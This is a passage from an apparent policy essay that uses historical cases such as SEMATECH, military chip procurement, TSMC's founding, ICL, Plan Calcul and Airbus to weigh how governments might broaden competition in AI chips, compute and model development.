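Model developers can reach buyers more easily than telephone makers could. OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly to customers over the internet, and no single company can disconnect them from most of the market. Public compute might therefore help a new developer more than free patents helped Bell's rivals. This could change if most people came to use AI through phones, office software or cloud services whose owners favoured their own models.

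Accelerators are a closer parallel, because Google mostly uses AI chips it designed itself. A start-up with a better chip may find it hard to sell to Google, even if a government has paid for the design and secured capacity at a foundry. But Google's own chips are only about a fifth of the world's stock of AI chips, whereas Western Electric had more than 90 percent of its market. The start-up can still approach other large customers, at least until they also switch to their own chips.

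A government that funds such a start-up could also promise to buy its chips, or forbid cloud companies to sign exclusive supply contracts. In the invented telephone example, such support would have done more than waiving the royalty. But neither measure would work without a capable entrant. Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023), in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T*, expect a break-up to help innovation if competitors are ready to enter once the exclusion ends. Telephone equipment had such competitors in 1984, including established foreign manufacturers. EUV lithography has none today, so giving newcomers better access to buyers would not soon produce a second supplier.

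## American chips: military buying and the SEMATECH consortium

Unlike Bell's rivals in telephone equipment, early American chip makers had a large customer willing to buy from newcomers. In the 1950s and 1960s the US military bought transistors and integrated circuits from firms that had never supplied it before, and new firms came to lead the industry. When the government set out to rescue American chip makers in 1987, it supported established firms instead, paying half the budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium of 14 producers.

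### Research money and orders

The transistor appeared in late 1947, shortly before the Cold War drove up American defence spending, and the armed forces wanted it for radar, missiles and computers. By 1953 the Defense Department was paying for pilot production lines at AT&T, General Electric, Raytheon, Sylvania and RCA, all established electronics companies. In the late 1950s federal money covered nearly a quarter of the industry's research, according to *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011).

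Most of the research money went to established firms even as they lost the market to new firms. Mowery cites the economist John Tilton's finding that new firms received 22 percent of federal research contracts in 1959 but made 63 percent of semiconductor sales. New firms also made 69 percent of sales to the military that year, according to a figure from Mowery and Richard Nelson quoted in Ran's *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises in the Development of U.S. Electronics* (2007).

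| 1959 | Established firms | New firms |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research money | 78% | 22% |
| All semiconductor sales | 37% | 63% |
| Semiconductor sales to the military | 31% | 69% |

So the government gave new firms about a fifth of its research money but more than two-thirds of its orders. This is probably because officials who fund research must choose a company before there is anything to test, which makes a famous laboratory the safe choice, while officials who buy transistors can test whether they work.

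Military orders could also pay for research indirectly. In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. The military funded little of this work, but the company expected the military to buy the result. Mowery compares the prospect of a large contract to a prize. Meanwhile, the Air Force was paying Westinghouse to make electronics smaller, and the Army was paying RCA to do the same. Both programmes failed. Mowery and Nelson, quoted by Ran, suggest that the work may have helped put the two companies behind when integrated circuits arrived.

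"New" in these figures means new to semiconductors. Texas Instruments already had other businesses, and former employees of established electronics firms founded most of the other new firms. New firms had 63 percent of the whole market, so the military was only a little more open to them than other customers were. Ran found that a few top companies made most of the electronics industry's sales to the government, although officials tried to support small businesses.

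Military buying evidently does not disperse an industry by itself. The government was also a crucial early customer for computers, but IBM increasingly dominated commercial sales by the late 1950s. IBM had supplied more than fifty large computers for the SAGE air-defence network, and Mowery attributes its lead partly to that experience and partly to the sales and manufacturing skills it had built up in office equipment.

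### Second sourcing

When the military ordered chips, it required the supplier to develop a second source, another American firm that could make an electronically and functionally identical part. Otherwise, a weapon designed around one company's chip would be late if that company had production trouble or left the business. The supplier had to share its design with the second firm, along with enough knowledge of its production process for the two firms' chips to match.

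Once a chip had a second source, its inventor could no longer hold up a missile programme by refusing to deliver. The second firm also learned a production process it could use for other customers. The rule probably made it easier for officials to buy from an untried company, because another firm could take over.

Mowery argues that second sourcing and Bell's transistor licences increased the number of firms and the number of technical approaches they tried, while strong competition eliminated the weaker ones. The two policies overlapped and both spread know-how, so it is hard to separate their effects.

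### From only customer to minor customer

In 1962 the government bought every integrated circuit sold in the United States, and by 1978 its share had fallen to a tenth. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Year | Total US sales | Government share | Government purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $4 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | 55% | $43 million |
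| 1969 | $413 million | 36% | $149 million |
| 1974 | $1,204 million | 20% | $241 million |
| 1978 | $2,080 million | 10% | $208 million |

Government purchases kept growing until at least 1974, but private demand grew much faster, partly because of the early orders. Tilton estimated that each doubling of total past output cut the production cost of early semiconductors by 20 to 30 percent, so military orders gave producers the volume they needed to bring costs down to a level computer makers would pay.

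This shift also reduced the government's influence over what the industry made. By 1980 the Defense Department no longer bought enough chips to direct the industry, and it worried that military chips were falling behind commercial ones. It started a programme to develop very fast integrated circuits to military specifications, at a planned cost of a little over $200 million over six years. The programme took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. Mowery regards it as evidence of how little influence the government had left.

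### Integrated producers in Europe and Japan

Large companies that made both components and finished equipment dominated electronics in Europe and Japan, while the United States had many specialised chip makers. Western European defence ministries gave most of their research money and orders to established suppliers. European governments also spent less overall than the United States and put a larger share into government and university laboratories, where the work had little connection to commercial products. Britain was cutting back its missile and space programmes just as the United States was expanding its own.

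An industry of integrated producers is harder for new firms to enter because the main customers make their own equipment, as they did in telephones. But this comparison cannot isolate the effect of buying from new firms, because the American programmes were also larger and better timed.

The wide diffusion of know-how in the American chip industry had helped new firms enter, but it also reduced the reward for developing some kinds of know-how, a weakness that became important later. In *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Webre (1987) estimated that chip companies spent only 10 to 15 percent of their research money on manufacturing technology. Rivals could easily copy a better production method, so firms preferred to invest in new designs they could keep to themselves. Many makers of chip-making equipment were too small to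 fill the gap.

### The consortium of 1987

Japanese firms rapidly gained share in the world chip market in the early 1980s and drove most American producers out of standard memory chips. Many Americans partly credited Japan's Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) project of 1976–1980, in which the government gave companies seed money to research manufacturing technology together. American producers also complained that Japan shut out foreign chips once a Japanese firm could make an equivalent. The American producers modelled SEMATECH on the VLSI project, and a Defense Department advisory board backed public funding, arguing that American weapons depended on a healthy domestic chip industry.

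SEMATECH's 14 members included Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments, which had been a newcomer in the 1950s. Together they had more than 80 percent of American chip production capacity. The budget was roughly $200 million a year, about half of it from the Defense Department. Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, but no less than $1 million and no more than $15 million, and sent engineers to the consortium's plant in Austin, Texas.

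Only American-owned firms could join SEMATECH, and it turned away a Japanese-owned applicant in 1988. Irwin and Klenow (1996) say in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that the applicant was Hitachi's American subsidiary, but Flamm and Wang say in *SEMATECH Revisited* that it was NEC.

SEMATECH's members first planned to develop production methods together, but the plan failed because they competed in too many markets to share their most sensitive knowledge. SEMATECH turned instead to its members' equipment suppliers, which were also struggling. By 1989, four of the top five equipment suppliers were Japanese, according to *Federal Research* (1990), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half its budget that year.

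This could have strengthened a layer that had few American firms left. Auditors interviewed executives from seven members for GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991), and all seven reported improvements in their own operations. Three said they would probably buy more American equipment. But projects with the two main American makers of lithography machines, GCA and Silicon Valley Group, were behind schedule, and the executives doubted that either would sell enough to compete. Neither became a rival to ASML in the most advanced scanners. Some important American equipment makers left the business despite SEMATECH's support, and members did not always buy the machines they had helped pay for.

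Three chip makers quit SEMATECH over its shift toward funding equipment companies. They had joined to develop better production processes. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later.

### Complaints from outside

T.J. Rodgers, who ran the chip maker Cypress Semiconductor, was the best-known critic. In *High-Tech Hoax* (Rodgers, 1993), he complained to Congress that SEMATECH had begun with only "14 giants" out of hundreds of American semiconductor companies. Small firms objected mainly to the cost of joining and the treatment of firms that stayed out.

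The dues were regressive, with the smallest firms paying more than the standard 1 percent of sales and the largest paying less. A firm with sales of $20 million would have paid $1 million, or 5 percent, while one with sales of $5 billion would have paid $15 million, or 0.3 percent. An early version of the plan capped each company's contribution so that none could dominate the consortium, but a cap also lowers the rate the largest members pay. Cypress had grown to about $250 million in sales by 1993, so it would have paid the standard rate. Having to send staff may have been a bigger obstacle. Smaller firms said they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more, and doubted that they would have much say over the research if they joined.

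The second grievance seems stronger. At first, an equipment maker that developed a product with SEMATECH's help had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. Members also had exclusive use of SEMATECH's patents and know-how for two years. In a later article, *semiconductor subsidies tried and failed*, Rodgers said he had obtained a signed contract containing the one-year holdback after the consortium had denied keeping a machine from outsiders. The industry moved to a new generation of chips about every two years, so a one-year delay could put a non-member half a generation behind. Non-members' taxes also helped fund the consortium.

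SEMATECH's defenders replied that its results would reach everyone through the equipment, and that members needed some advantage over firms that paid nothing. Webre had expected the results to spread quickly and thought the consortium unlikely to become a barrier to competition. SEMATECH dropped the holdback in late 1991 after protests from non-members and from the equipment makers, who were losing sales. It also ended the exclusive licences. Members kept the right to buy new equipment first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months. They stayed on these terms, which suggests that the original restrictions were stricter than necessary, although a few firms left soon afterwards for other reasons.

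### Members' research spending

Irwin and Klenow tested whether SEMATECH made its members do more research or let them do the same research more cheaply. Members' total research spending would rise if they used the consortium to commit themselves to work that also benefits rivals, and fall if they shared results instead of each repeating the same experiments.

An example with 14 equal members that each pay $1 illustrates the second possibility. The government doubles the total to $28, and every member can use all the results. If a dollar of joint research is worth θ dollars of a member's own research, each member can cut its own research spending by 28θ dollars without losing any knowledge. After paying $1 in dues, it saves 28θ − 1 dollars.

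Irwin and Klenow used accounts from 71 American firms between 1970 and 1993 to compare how research spending as a share of sales changed after firms joined SEMATECH with how it changed at firms that never joined. After controlling for each firm's usual spending, its age, its spending in the previous year and industry-wide conditions, they found that membership was associated with a fall in that share of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a fall of 1.4 points comes to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of research spending by all the firms in the sample.

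In the example with equal members, dues are 1 percent of sales, so a fall in research spending of 1.4 percent of sales means 28θ − 1 = 1.4, and θ is about 0.09. A dollar of joint research would then have replaced only about 9 cents of a member's own research, but each member got the use of 28 dollars of joint research for every dollar it paid in dues. Non-members got no such saving until the results reached them.

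Irwin and Klenow concluded that members were sharing research, and that sharing needs no subsidy because it pays for itself. They also found that members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales relative to other firms. If SEMATECH caused that increase, public money widened the lead of established producers. But the increase is several times the estimated saving on research, so most of it probably had other causes. Their productivity estimates were too imprecise to be informative.

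The research estimate is fairly shaky. The sample included only six of the 14 members, because companies such as IBM and AT&T did not make chips as their main business. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found that 12 of the 71 firms did not directly make or design semiconductors. They also found errors in the published results, and one of the estimates almost disappeared when they reran it. They added 46 firms and five years of data, but the results still changed a good deal with the method and the choice of firms. They think SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but that this does not show whether the subsidy was justified. For example, sharing the early stages of a project can make it profitable to pursue later stages that no firm would have attempted alone.

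Flamm and Wang put more weight on the fact that members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. This is good evidence that SEMATECH was useful to them, and some evidence that they could have afforded it without the government, at least by then. An earlier study of share prices found signs that non-members gained a little when SEMATECH announced technical results.

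### Other causes

American chip makers recovered after 1987, but little of the recovery can be confidently credited to SEMATECH. Their shipments were already rising that summer, when the consortium had barely begun. The dollar had fallen, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A 1986 trade agreement with Japan had set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips, and the first of these quadrupled the US price of the most common type overnight. Demand was also moving from memory chips to microprocessors, where Intel was strong. Later, new South Korean and Taiwanese chip makers took business from Japanese firms and bought American equipment. Rodgers credits a generation of American companies founded in the 1980s, including Cypress.

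Other factors may also explain why new firms succeeded in the earlier period. Sales of integrated circuits grew by nearly 50 percent a year between 1962 and 1978, so new firms could grow without established ones shrinking. The technology was young, and established makers of vacuum tubes had little relevant experience to protect them from competition. By 1987 the leading firms had decades of experience making chips, so a programme of military orders might not have helped a new firm succeed as Texas Instruments had.

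Still, some of the difference came from policy design. The military paid for working chips and made suppliers teach a competitor how to produce them. SEMATECH paid for research before anyone knew the results, let members choose the projects, and for its first four years made nonmembers wait a year for the resulting equipment. Neither a growing market nor a young technology explains that delay.

### Orders and second sources in AI

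A government that wants more AI developers could place orders with new ones instead of funding their research. It would have less influence than the Pentagon had in 1962, because frontier developers already sell to businesses and consumers around the world. Government orders may matter more for products that have few private customers so far, such as a new type of AI chip. Even then, the government would need to buy from suppliers with no track record, which European defence ministries rarely did.

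Second sourcing is harder to copy with AI models. An agency can write its software so that models from two developers are interchangeable, which spreads its orders without teaching either developer anything. A true second source would need the first developer's trained model or training methods. Sharing those would create another capable developer, but also another place to steal them from.

A second source also shifts power towards the buyer. If one developer refuses to let an army use its model for a particular purpose, the army can switch to another. The military wanted this protection in the 1960s, in case a supplier could not or would not deliver. With AI, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks on how a government uses the technology, and a second willing supplier weakens that check.

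## Taiwan's state-founded chip foundry

The American military helped new chip makers by buying from them. Taiwan's government went further and helped found one, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), in 1987. TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, which allowed firms such as Nvidia to sell chips without owning a factory. Nearly every designer of advanced AI chips now depends on it.

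### From RCA to TSMC

In the mid-1970s Taiwan could assemble electronics but not make chips. Most of its companies were small or medium-sized, so the government's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) took the risk instead. In 1976 it licensed a chip-making process from RCA, sent engineers to the United States to learn it, and then built a pilot plant.

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) describes how ITRI's electronics laboratory then moved its pilot plant closer to the technological frontier and learned related steps, such as computer-aided design. The laboratory passed the technology to private industry through licences and spin-off companies, first United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) in 1980 and later TSMC. The government drew in other firms with an industrial park, cheap land and loans, and tax breaks. All of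 this depended on a willing foreign partner. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

When TSMC was founded, the government's development fund held 48.3 percent of the shares, the Dutch electronics company Philips held 27.5 percent, and private Taiwanese investors held 24.2 percent. The government put in about $100 million (Bown and Wang 2024, *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*). Philips also contributed technology and early orders. The state has since sold most of its shares and now holds about 6 percent.

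American policy also helped, though unintentionally. The 1986 trade agreement that kept the price of Japanese chips high made it easier for firms in other countries to enter the market profitably, and Bown and Wang give TSMC as an example.

### A factory with no chips of its own

Most leading chip companies of the 1980s designed chips and made them in their own factories. A designer without a factory had to rent spare capacity from one of these companies. That meant showing its design to a possible competitor, which would probably put its own chips first when the factory was busy. TSMC had no chips of its own to put first. From 1995, stronger international protection for patents and trade secrets made designers more confident that a foundry would not leak their work to another client.

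A foundry also spreads the cost of a factory over many customers. A leading-edge factory now costs around $20 billion, and hardly any designer could fill one with its own orders. A foundry's customers each pay for a share of the factory through the price of a wafer, the silicon disc on which the foundry makes many chips at once.

Bown and Wang's lists of the ten largest chip companies by revenue show how far this changed the industry. No company without a factory made the list in 1980, 1990 or 2000. Qualcomm was on it in 2010, and by 2020 Broadcom, Nvidia and Apple had joined it. Companies without factories now make up roughly 90 percent of all chip firms and earn a third of the industry's revenue, according to Goldberg and colleagues.

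One firm still dominates the market for AI accelerators, despite easy entry into chip design. But Google could design its own accelerator without having to run a factory, and a start-up can do the same if it can raise the money and get a place in the foundry's schedule.

### Where manufacturing went

TSMC had 72.5 percent of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9 percent and the Chinese foundry SMIC 5.4 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These three shares give a concentration index of about 5,320, and the many small foundries add almost nothing to it.

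The figures cover all foundry work, including simple chips for cars and household appliances. *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, by techsoda, puts TSMC's share of the advanced logic chips used in AI servers at more than 90 percent. Akimitsu gives about the same figure for Taiwan as a whole. Nvidia, Broadcom and Marvell compete to supply AI chips, but the market researcher TrendForce notes that all three rely heavily on TSMC to make them.

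Demand exceeds what TSMC can make, so it has to ration its output. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company works with customers to allocate wafers among different kinds of AI processor. It also checks the progress of data centres, down to the buildings and racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage. A chip designer whose customers are slow to build could therefore be moved back in the queue. Wei also said that TSMC could not raise its prices four- or fivefold because its customers would not survive. This restraint makes sense for a company that needs customers, but no rival is large enough to enforce it.

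### How learning favours the largest producer

Goldberg and colleagues estimated how fast foundries' costs fall with experience. They used more than 17,000 survey responses from chip designers, who reported the prices and quantities of the wafers they bought between 2004 and 2019. The survey did not include foundries' costs, so they inferred them from prices using a model of how foundries compete. Their estimate depends heavily on what counts as experience.

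| What counts as experience | Fall in cost per doubling | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A foundry's own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Its output of other technologies as well | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Foreign output of the same technology as well | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

The estimate rises because of how latecomers price their chips. When Taiwan and Japan introduced a new generation of chips, prices there started high and fell quickly. China entered later at a lower price, which then fell slowly. If foundries learn only from their own output, the slow fall in China's price suggests that there is little to learn. If latecomers also pick up part of what the pioneers learned, China's low starting price is itself a result of learning.

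Goldberg and colleagues prefer the last estimate, which is close to the 20 percent that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips in 1994. In that version, a foundry's experience with a technology is approximately

experience = own output + 0.18 × own output of other technologies + 0.14 × foreign output of the same technology

and its unit cost is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.36. A wafer made at home therefore teaches a foundry about seven times as much as one made abroad.

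Suppose a leading foundry has made 800,000 wafers of some technology and a foreign rival has made 100,000. Ignoring other technologies, the leader's experience is 800,000 + 0.14 × 100,000 = 814,000, and the rival's is 100,000 + 0.14 × 800,000 = 212,000. The leader has 3.84 times as much experience, so its unit cost is 3.84 to the power −0.36, or about 62 percent, of the rival's. Without spillover, it would be 47 percent.

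Suppose a customer wants another 100,000 wafers. If the leader gets the order, its unit cost drops to 60 percent of the rival's. If the rival gets it, the leader's advantage shrinks, and its unit cost is 70 percent of the rival's. The order would help the rival far more, but the customer has strong reason to give it to the leader. To match the leader's cost, the rival would need a subsidy of about 38 percent of its own unit cost.

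Experience also carries over to the next generation of chips, so a rival can't start on equal terms by waiting for it. If the leader has made 2 million wafers of older technologies and the rival 500,000, the leader's cost is already about 39 percent lower when both start on a technology that nobody has made before.

The leader may also cut its prices to win orders and the experience that comes with them. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese foundries would typically have charged 9 percent more if they had ignored the effect of current orders on their future costs, the largest difference for any country in the study. This incentive probably matters less now that TSMC has more orders than it can fill. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* describes price rises of 5 to 10 percent on TSMC's most advanced processes from January 2026.

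The study's survey records the country where each foundry is located but not which foundry it is, so the estimates for Taiwan mostly reflect TSMC but also include UMC. The data end in 2019, before the AI boom. The spillover may also partly reflect better machines from suppliers such as ASML, which every foundry can buy, rather than foundries learning from one another. Better machines would still help latecomers, but only those whose governments can get them the machines.

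### Did the state cause the concentration?

The state very probably caused TSMC to exist. It paid for the pilot plant and supplied almost half the capital, and no private Taiwanese group seems to have been ready to do either. But I think the evidence is mostly against the state having also caused TSMC's dominance.

State backing was not enough to keep UMC or GlobalFoundries at the frontier. UMC came out of the same institute as TSMC seven years earlier, with the same kind of state backing, but in 2018 it stopped trying to make the most advanced chips. GlobalFoundries, whose main owner was Abu Dhabi's wealthy state investment fund, stopped in the same year.

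Taiwan also does not seem to have subsidised production more than its competitors did. Goldberg and colleagues treat any cost difference that their model cannot otherwise explain as a subsidy. On that measure, production costs between 2004 and 2019 were 4.3 percent lower in the United States than in Taiwan, 6.6 percent lower in South Korea and 6.8 percent lower in Japan, so Taiwan subsidised least. The method is indirect, since anything else that raised costs in Taiwan would make its subsidies look smaller, and it leaves out support for research. An OECD study that counted tax breaks and grants, however, listed Taiwan among the major supporters. Wei told analysts that TSMC gets government support, "although we don't announce it".

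Customers' choices explain more. Apple moved its phone processors from Samsung, which sells competing phones, to TSMC in the mid-2010s. Large orders like this paid for new factories and added to TSMC's experience. Leaving is also hard, because a designer must adapt its chip to a foundry's process, test it and reserve capacity. Wei contrasted this with buying milk, where a shopper who dislikes one brand can go to another store, and said that customers wait about five years to benefit from choosing a foundry.

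Capital costs keep most newcomers out. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, roughly the price of three leading-edge factories. A foundry with Samsung's share of the market takes in about $13 billion a year, less than one factory costs. Samsung and Intel can still afford to build factories because Samsung also earns large profits from memory chips and Intel has US government backing.

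Samsung and Intel have lacked reliable production. Tom's Hardware reports that too few of Samsung's most advanced chips work for it to take large orders, and that Intel's newest process will not reach normal industry yields until 2027. This may be changing. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) states that Intel and Samsung both had chips of the newest generation, 2-nanometre, on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. According to Zeng (2026), Samsung also has a $16.5 billion agreement with Tesla and an order for an Nvidia AI chip. TSMC has sold out its 3-nanometre capacity through 2027, which is pushing some customers towards its rivals.

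Elon Musk's companies plan a chip factory called Terafab, which could become a new competitor to TSMC. In October 2026 TSMC was discussing a partnership with them, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared factory, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on that month's earnings call. If the talks succeed on those terms, the partnership will add a factory without creating a new foundry company.

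The state's early help could still have had lasting effects, since learning from production turns a small lead into a larger one. But the wafers TSMC made in the 1980s are a tiny part of its experience today. Its early lead lasted only because it kept winning orders for each new generation of chips, and by then its customers were paying for its growth.

### A public AI facility without a rival

A government that built a large computing centre and opened it to every developer would be doing something similar to what Taiwan did. Developers would no longer need to own data centres, so more of them could probably train serious models. If the centre built no models of its own, it would have no commercial reason to favour one user over another.

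A public computing centre would still have to ration computing time. TSMC charges high prices but still has to choose among its customers, and a centre that offered computing time free or below cost would have a longer queue. A developer it refused could turn to a commercial cloud, but the centre would exist largely for developers that can't afford one.

Learning is less likely to entrench a computing centre than a foundry, because the centre's operator buys the same accelerators as everyone else and a newcomer can hire people who know how to run them. A public centre could still lack rivals, because private companies may not invest in a service that the government gives away. The subsidy would then keep competitors out for as long as it lasted.

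A neutral operator can also come under outside orders. In 2020, US export rules forced TSMC to stop making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, one of TSMC's largest customers, although the US government owned no part of TSMC. The rules worked because TSMC depended on American technology and Huawei had no equally good foundry to use instead. A government that wanted to cut off a user of its public AI centre would already own the machines.

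Two separately managed centres would give users an alternative, provided their software ran on both. This would cost more than one large centre, though probably much less than creating a second TSMC. Alternatively, the government could give developers money to spend with any provider. No single official could then cut a developer off from all computing, but much of the money would go to the few American companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

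## National champions: European computers, Airbus and Korean memory chips

Taiwan's government helped create new chip companies. Other governments have merged existing companies or favoured a few large ones, hoping to produce a national champion that could challenge a foreign leader. The argument for this is that concentrating an industry at home can make it less concentrated worldwide. Britain and France tried to build national champions in computers in the 1960s, but neither produced a lasting rival to IBM. Airbus did become a lasting rival to Boeing, and South Korea's conglomerates overtook the Japanese leaders in memory chips.

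### When a merger at home lowers concentration abroad

Suppose a government merges three equally sized home firms, which raises the home concentration index from 3,333 to 10,000. The merged firm then enters an export market that two foreign firms split 70 to 30. If it takes 20 percent of the market from the leader, that market's index falls from 5,800 to 3,800.

How far the index falls depends on which firm loses customers. When a newcomer takes x points of market share from a firm that had s points, the index falls by 2x(s − x). Taking 20 points from the leader lowers it by 2 × 20 × 50 = 2,000, but taking them from the smaller foreign firm lowers it by only 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. If the champion takes all 30 of the smaller firm's points, the index stays at 5,800 because one weak rival has replaced another.

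The merger also has to be necessary. If one of the three firms could have exported successfully on its own, the country has given up competition at home for nothing. Firms usually merge to pool money for fixed costs. Three firms that can each spend $300 million on research cannot separately develop a product that requires $900 million of research, but one merged firm might.

### ICL and the British government

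In March 1968 the British government announced that it was backing a merger of the country's main computer makers into International Computers Limited (ICL). It would pay £17 million over five years, of which £13.5 million was for research and £3.5 million bought 10.5 percent of the shares (Hansard, 1968). The government also got a seat on the board and did not refer the merger to the Monopolies Commission. A minister estimated that IBM had about three-quarters of world computer production. When a peer asked whether ICL's research money would compare with IBM's, the minister did not answer directly.

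ICL's small scale remained a problem. An opposition MP said in a 1981 debate that IBM had 15 times ICL's turnover (Hansard, 1981). ICL was spending about £60 million a year on research, roughly a tenth of its 1979 sales. If IBM spent the same share, ICL would have needed to spend about half its revenue to match a third of IBM's research spending.

ICL made about half its sales abroad, and its annual profit rose from £3 million in 1972 to £45 million in 1979. Then a recession, a strong pound and price cuts by IBM pushed it into loss. In 1981, less than 18 months after selling its shares in ICL, the British government guaranteed up to £200 million of loans to the company. It explained that more than £300 million worth of ICL equipment supported work in about 20 departments, including defence, tax collection and social security.

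The guarantee was supposed to last at most two years. In December 1983 it still stood at £150 million, and according to Hansard (1983) it would end in April 1986. Another minister, Hayhoe, warned in *Future of ICL* of further problems from "Government dependence on ICL computers". Buying British had made the state less dependent on IBM but had also tied it to a company it could not easily allow to fail.

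The telecommunications company STC took over ICL in 1984, and ICL later passed to Fujitsu (Computer History Museum, *International Computers and Tabulators, Ltd. (ICT)*). Fujitsu absorbed the brand in 2002 (Abram, *ICL a British flagship*).

### Plan Calcul and Bull

France had a stronger reason to want its own computers, because the United States had blocked its purchase of a large machine for its nuclear programme. President de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with Plan Calcul, which merged two French computer makers into the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII) and gave it subsidies and public orders. In *Plan Calcul*, Kuo (2022) used the programme's archives to show that the government had meant to build a commercial industry but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer.

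Even public bodies resisted buying from CII, the French champion. According to *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions*, the atomic energy authority insisted on the most powerful machines regardless of who made them, although its needs had helped start the programme. France's three largest commercial banks never bought from CII. Its protected market therefore consisted largely of the customers with the least power to refuse, such as civil air traffic control, which had to switch to CII machines that were incompatible with IBM's, and regional universities, which made do with CII's less powerful mainframes.

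An attempted alliance with Siemens and Philips failed. In 1975 France merged CII with Honeywell Bull, a French company under American control. Time described the original goal as a "chimera". The state nationalised the merged company, later called Bull, in the early 1980s and added the computer businesses of two other French groups. Bull stayed with mainframes and moved into personal computers too late. It made large losses and received more public money before the state partly privatised it in 1995.

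Nohara and Verdier (2001) argue in *Sources of Resilience in the Computer and Software Industries in France* that the subsidies made it very hard for new firms to enter the industry. Many entrants failed, and officials often arranged for the champion to absorb them. Managers from the civil service were slow to recognise new technology, and Bull's national mission required it to keep making mainframes.

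French software services did much better. Officials would not entrust sensitive government work to American companies, so firms such as Cap Gemini grew up as intermediaries between the state and American computer makers. By 1997 Cap Gemini was the third-largest supplier of computer services in Europe. Nohara and Verdier also credit France's engineering schools and the research institute set up under Plan Calcul, which had produced 49 start-ups. The software services industry had public customers and publicly trained staff, but many competing firms and no single champion.

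IBM eventually lost much of its power, mostly to American newcomers selling new kinds of product, such as DEC with minicomputers, Apple and Compaq with personal computers, and then Intel and Microsoft with the chips and software inside them. A national champion built to match IBM's mainframes was poorly placed to compete in these new markets.

### Airbus

In 1967 the French, British and German governments agreed to pay the entire cost of developing the first Airbus. Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* attributes the company's later success mainly to its attention to what airlines wanted. Public money probably also helped by convincing Boeing that its new rival would not give up.

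Government support for a new aircraft maker can deter a price war, as an example with invented numbers shows. Boeing can earn $15 billion on a type of aircraft if it has the market to itself. If a newcomer shares the market, each firm earns $6 billion, but the newcomer must first spend $5 billion on development, so it gains $1 billion. If Boeing starts a price war and each firm earns only $2 billion, the newcomer loses $3 billion. Fear of that loss may keep private investors out. A price war makes sense for Boeing if it expects the newcomer to leave, but not if governments will keep the newcomer in business, because Boeing would then earn $2 billion instead of $6 billion.

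In the example, Europe gains $1 billion from peaceful entry while Boeing's earnings fall by $9 billion. The world as a whole benefits only if airlines and passengers gain more than $8 billion from cheaper or better aircraft.

Neven and Seabright (1995) simulated the aircraft market with and without Airbus. They estimated that Airbus would earn a comfortable return on the public investment, mostly at the expense of Boeing's profits. Consumers would gain only modestly, because splitting production among more firms raises costs and because Airbus would weaken McDonnell Douglas, the other large American manufacturer, or drive it out. In *National and European Champions* (2005), Seabright thought later events had confirmed this assessment, though he noted that there were no reliable accounts with which to test it rigorously.

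Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Airlines that could once choose among three American makers of large jets now choose between Boeing and Airbus, so Airbus did not disperse the industry as measured by the number of firms. But Seabright doubts that American authorities would have allowed the 1997 takeover without Airbus as a competitor. In that case, the industry might have consisted of Boeing and a weak second firm. Airbus is a much stronger competitor than that firm would have been, and it is in a different jurisdiction.

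That second jurisdiction gives buyers only limited protection. Airbus aircraft contain many American parts, so the company needed US licences to sell to Iran. The United States withdrew the licences in 2018, when Iran Air had received three of the 100 jets it had ordered.

### Samsung, SK Hynix and the Korean state

South Korea made semiconductors a priority in its 1977–1981 development plan, when its income per person was about the same as Guatemala's. The government protected the home market, built an industrial estate for chip and computer makers, and founded a research institute, ETRI, to work with companies. Goldberg and colleagues report that public money paid for most of the country's semiconductor research through the 1980s. ETRI also pushed the chaebol, Korea's large family-controlled conglomerates, towards more advanced products.

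Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) were the three chaebol that made chips. Between 1983 and 1985 they formed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms, most of them American. They also bought American companies to get access to engineers and customers. Japanese firms shared much less, because they expected the Koreans to become competitors.

The 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan helped Samsung by raising memory prices as the company was trying to establish itself. Japanese companies then had roughly three-quarters of world sales of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and American companies had most of the rest. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s, and Korea overtook Japan later in the decade. Elpida, the last large Japanese producer, went bankrupt in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it.

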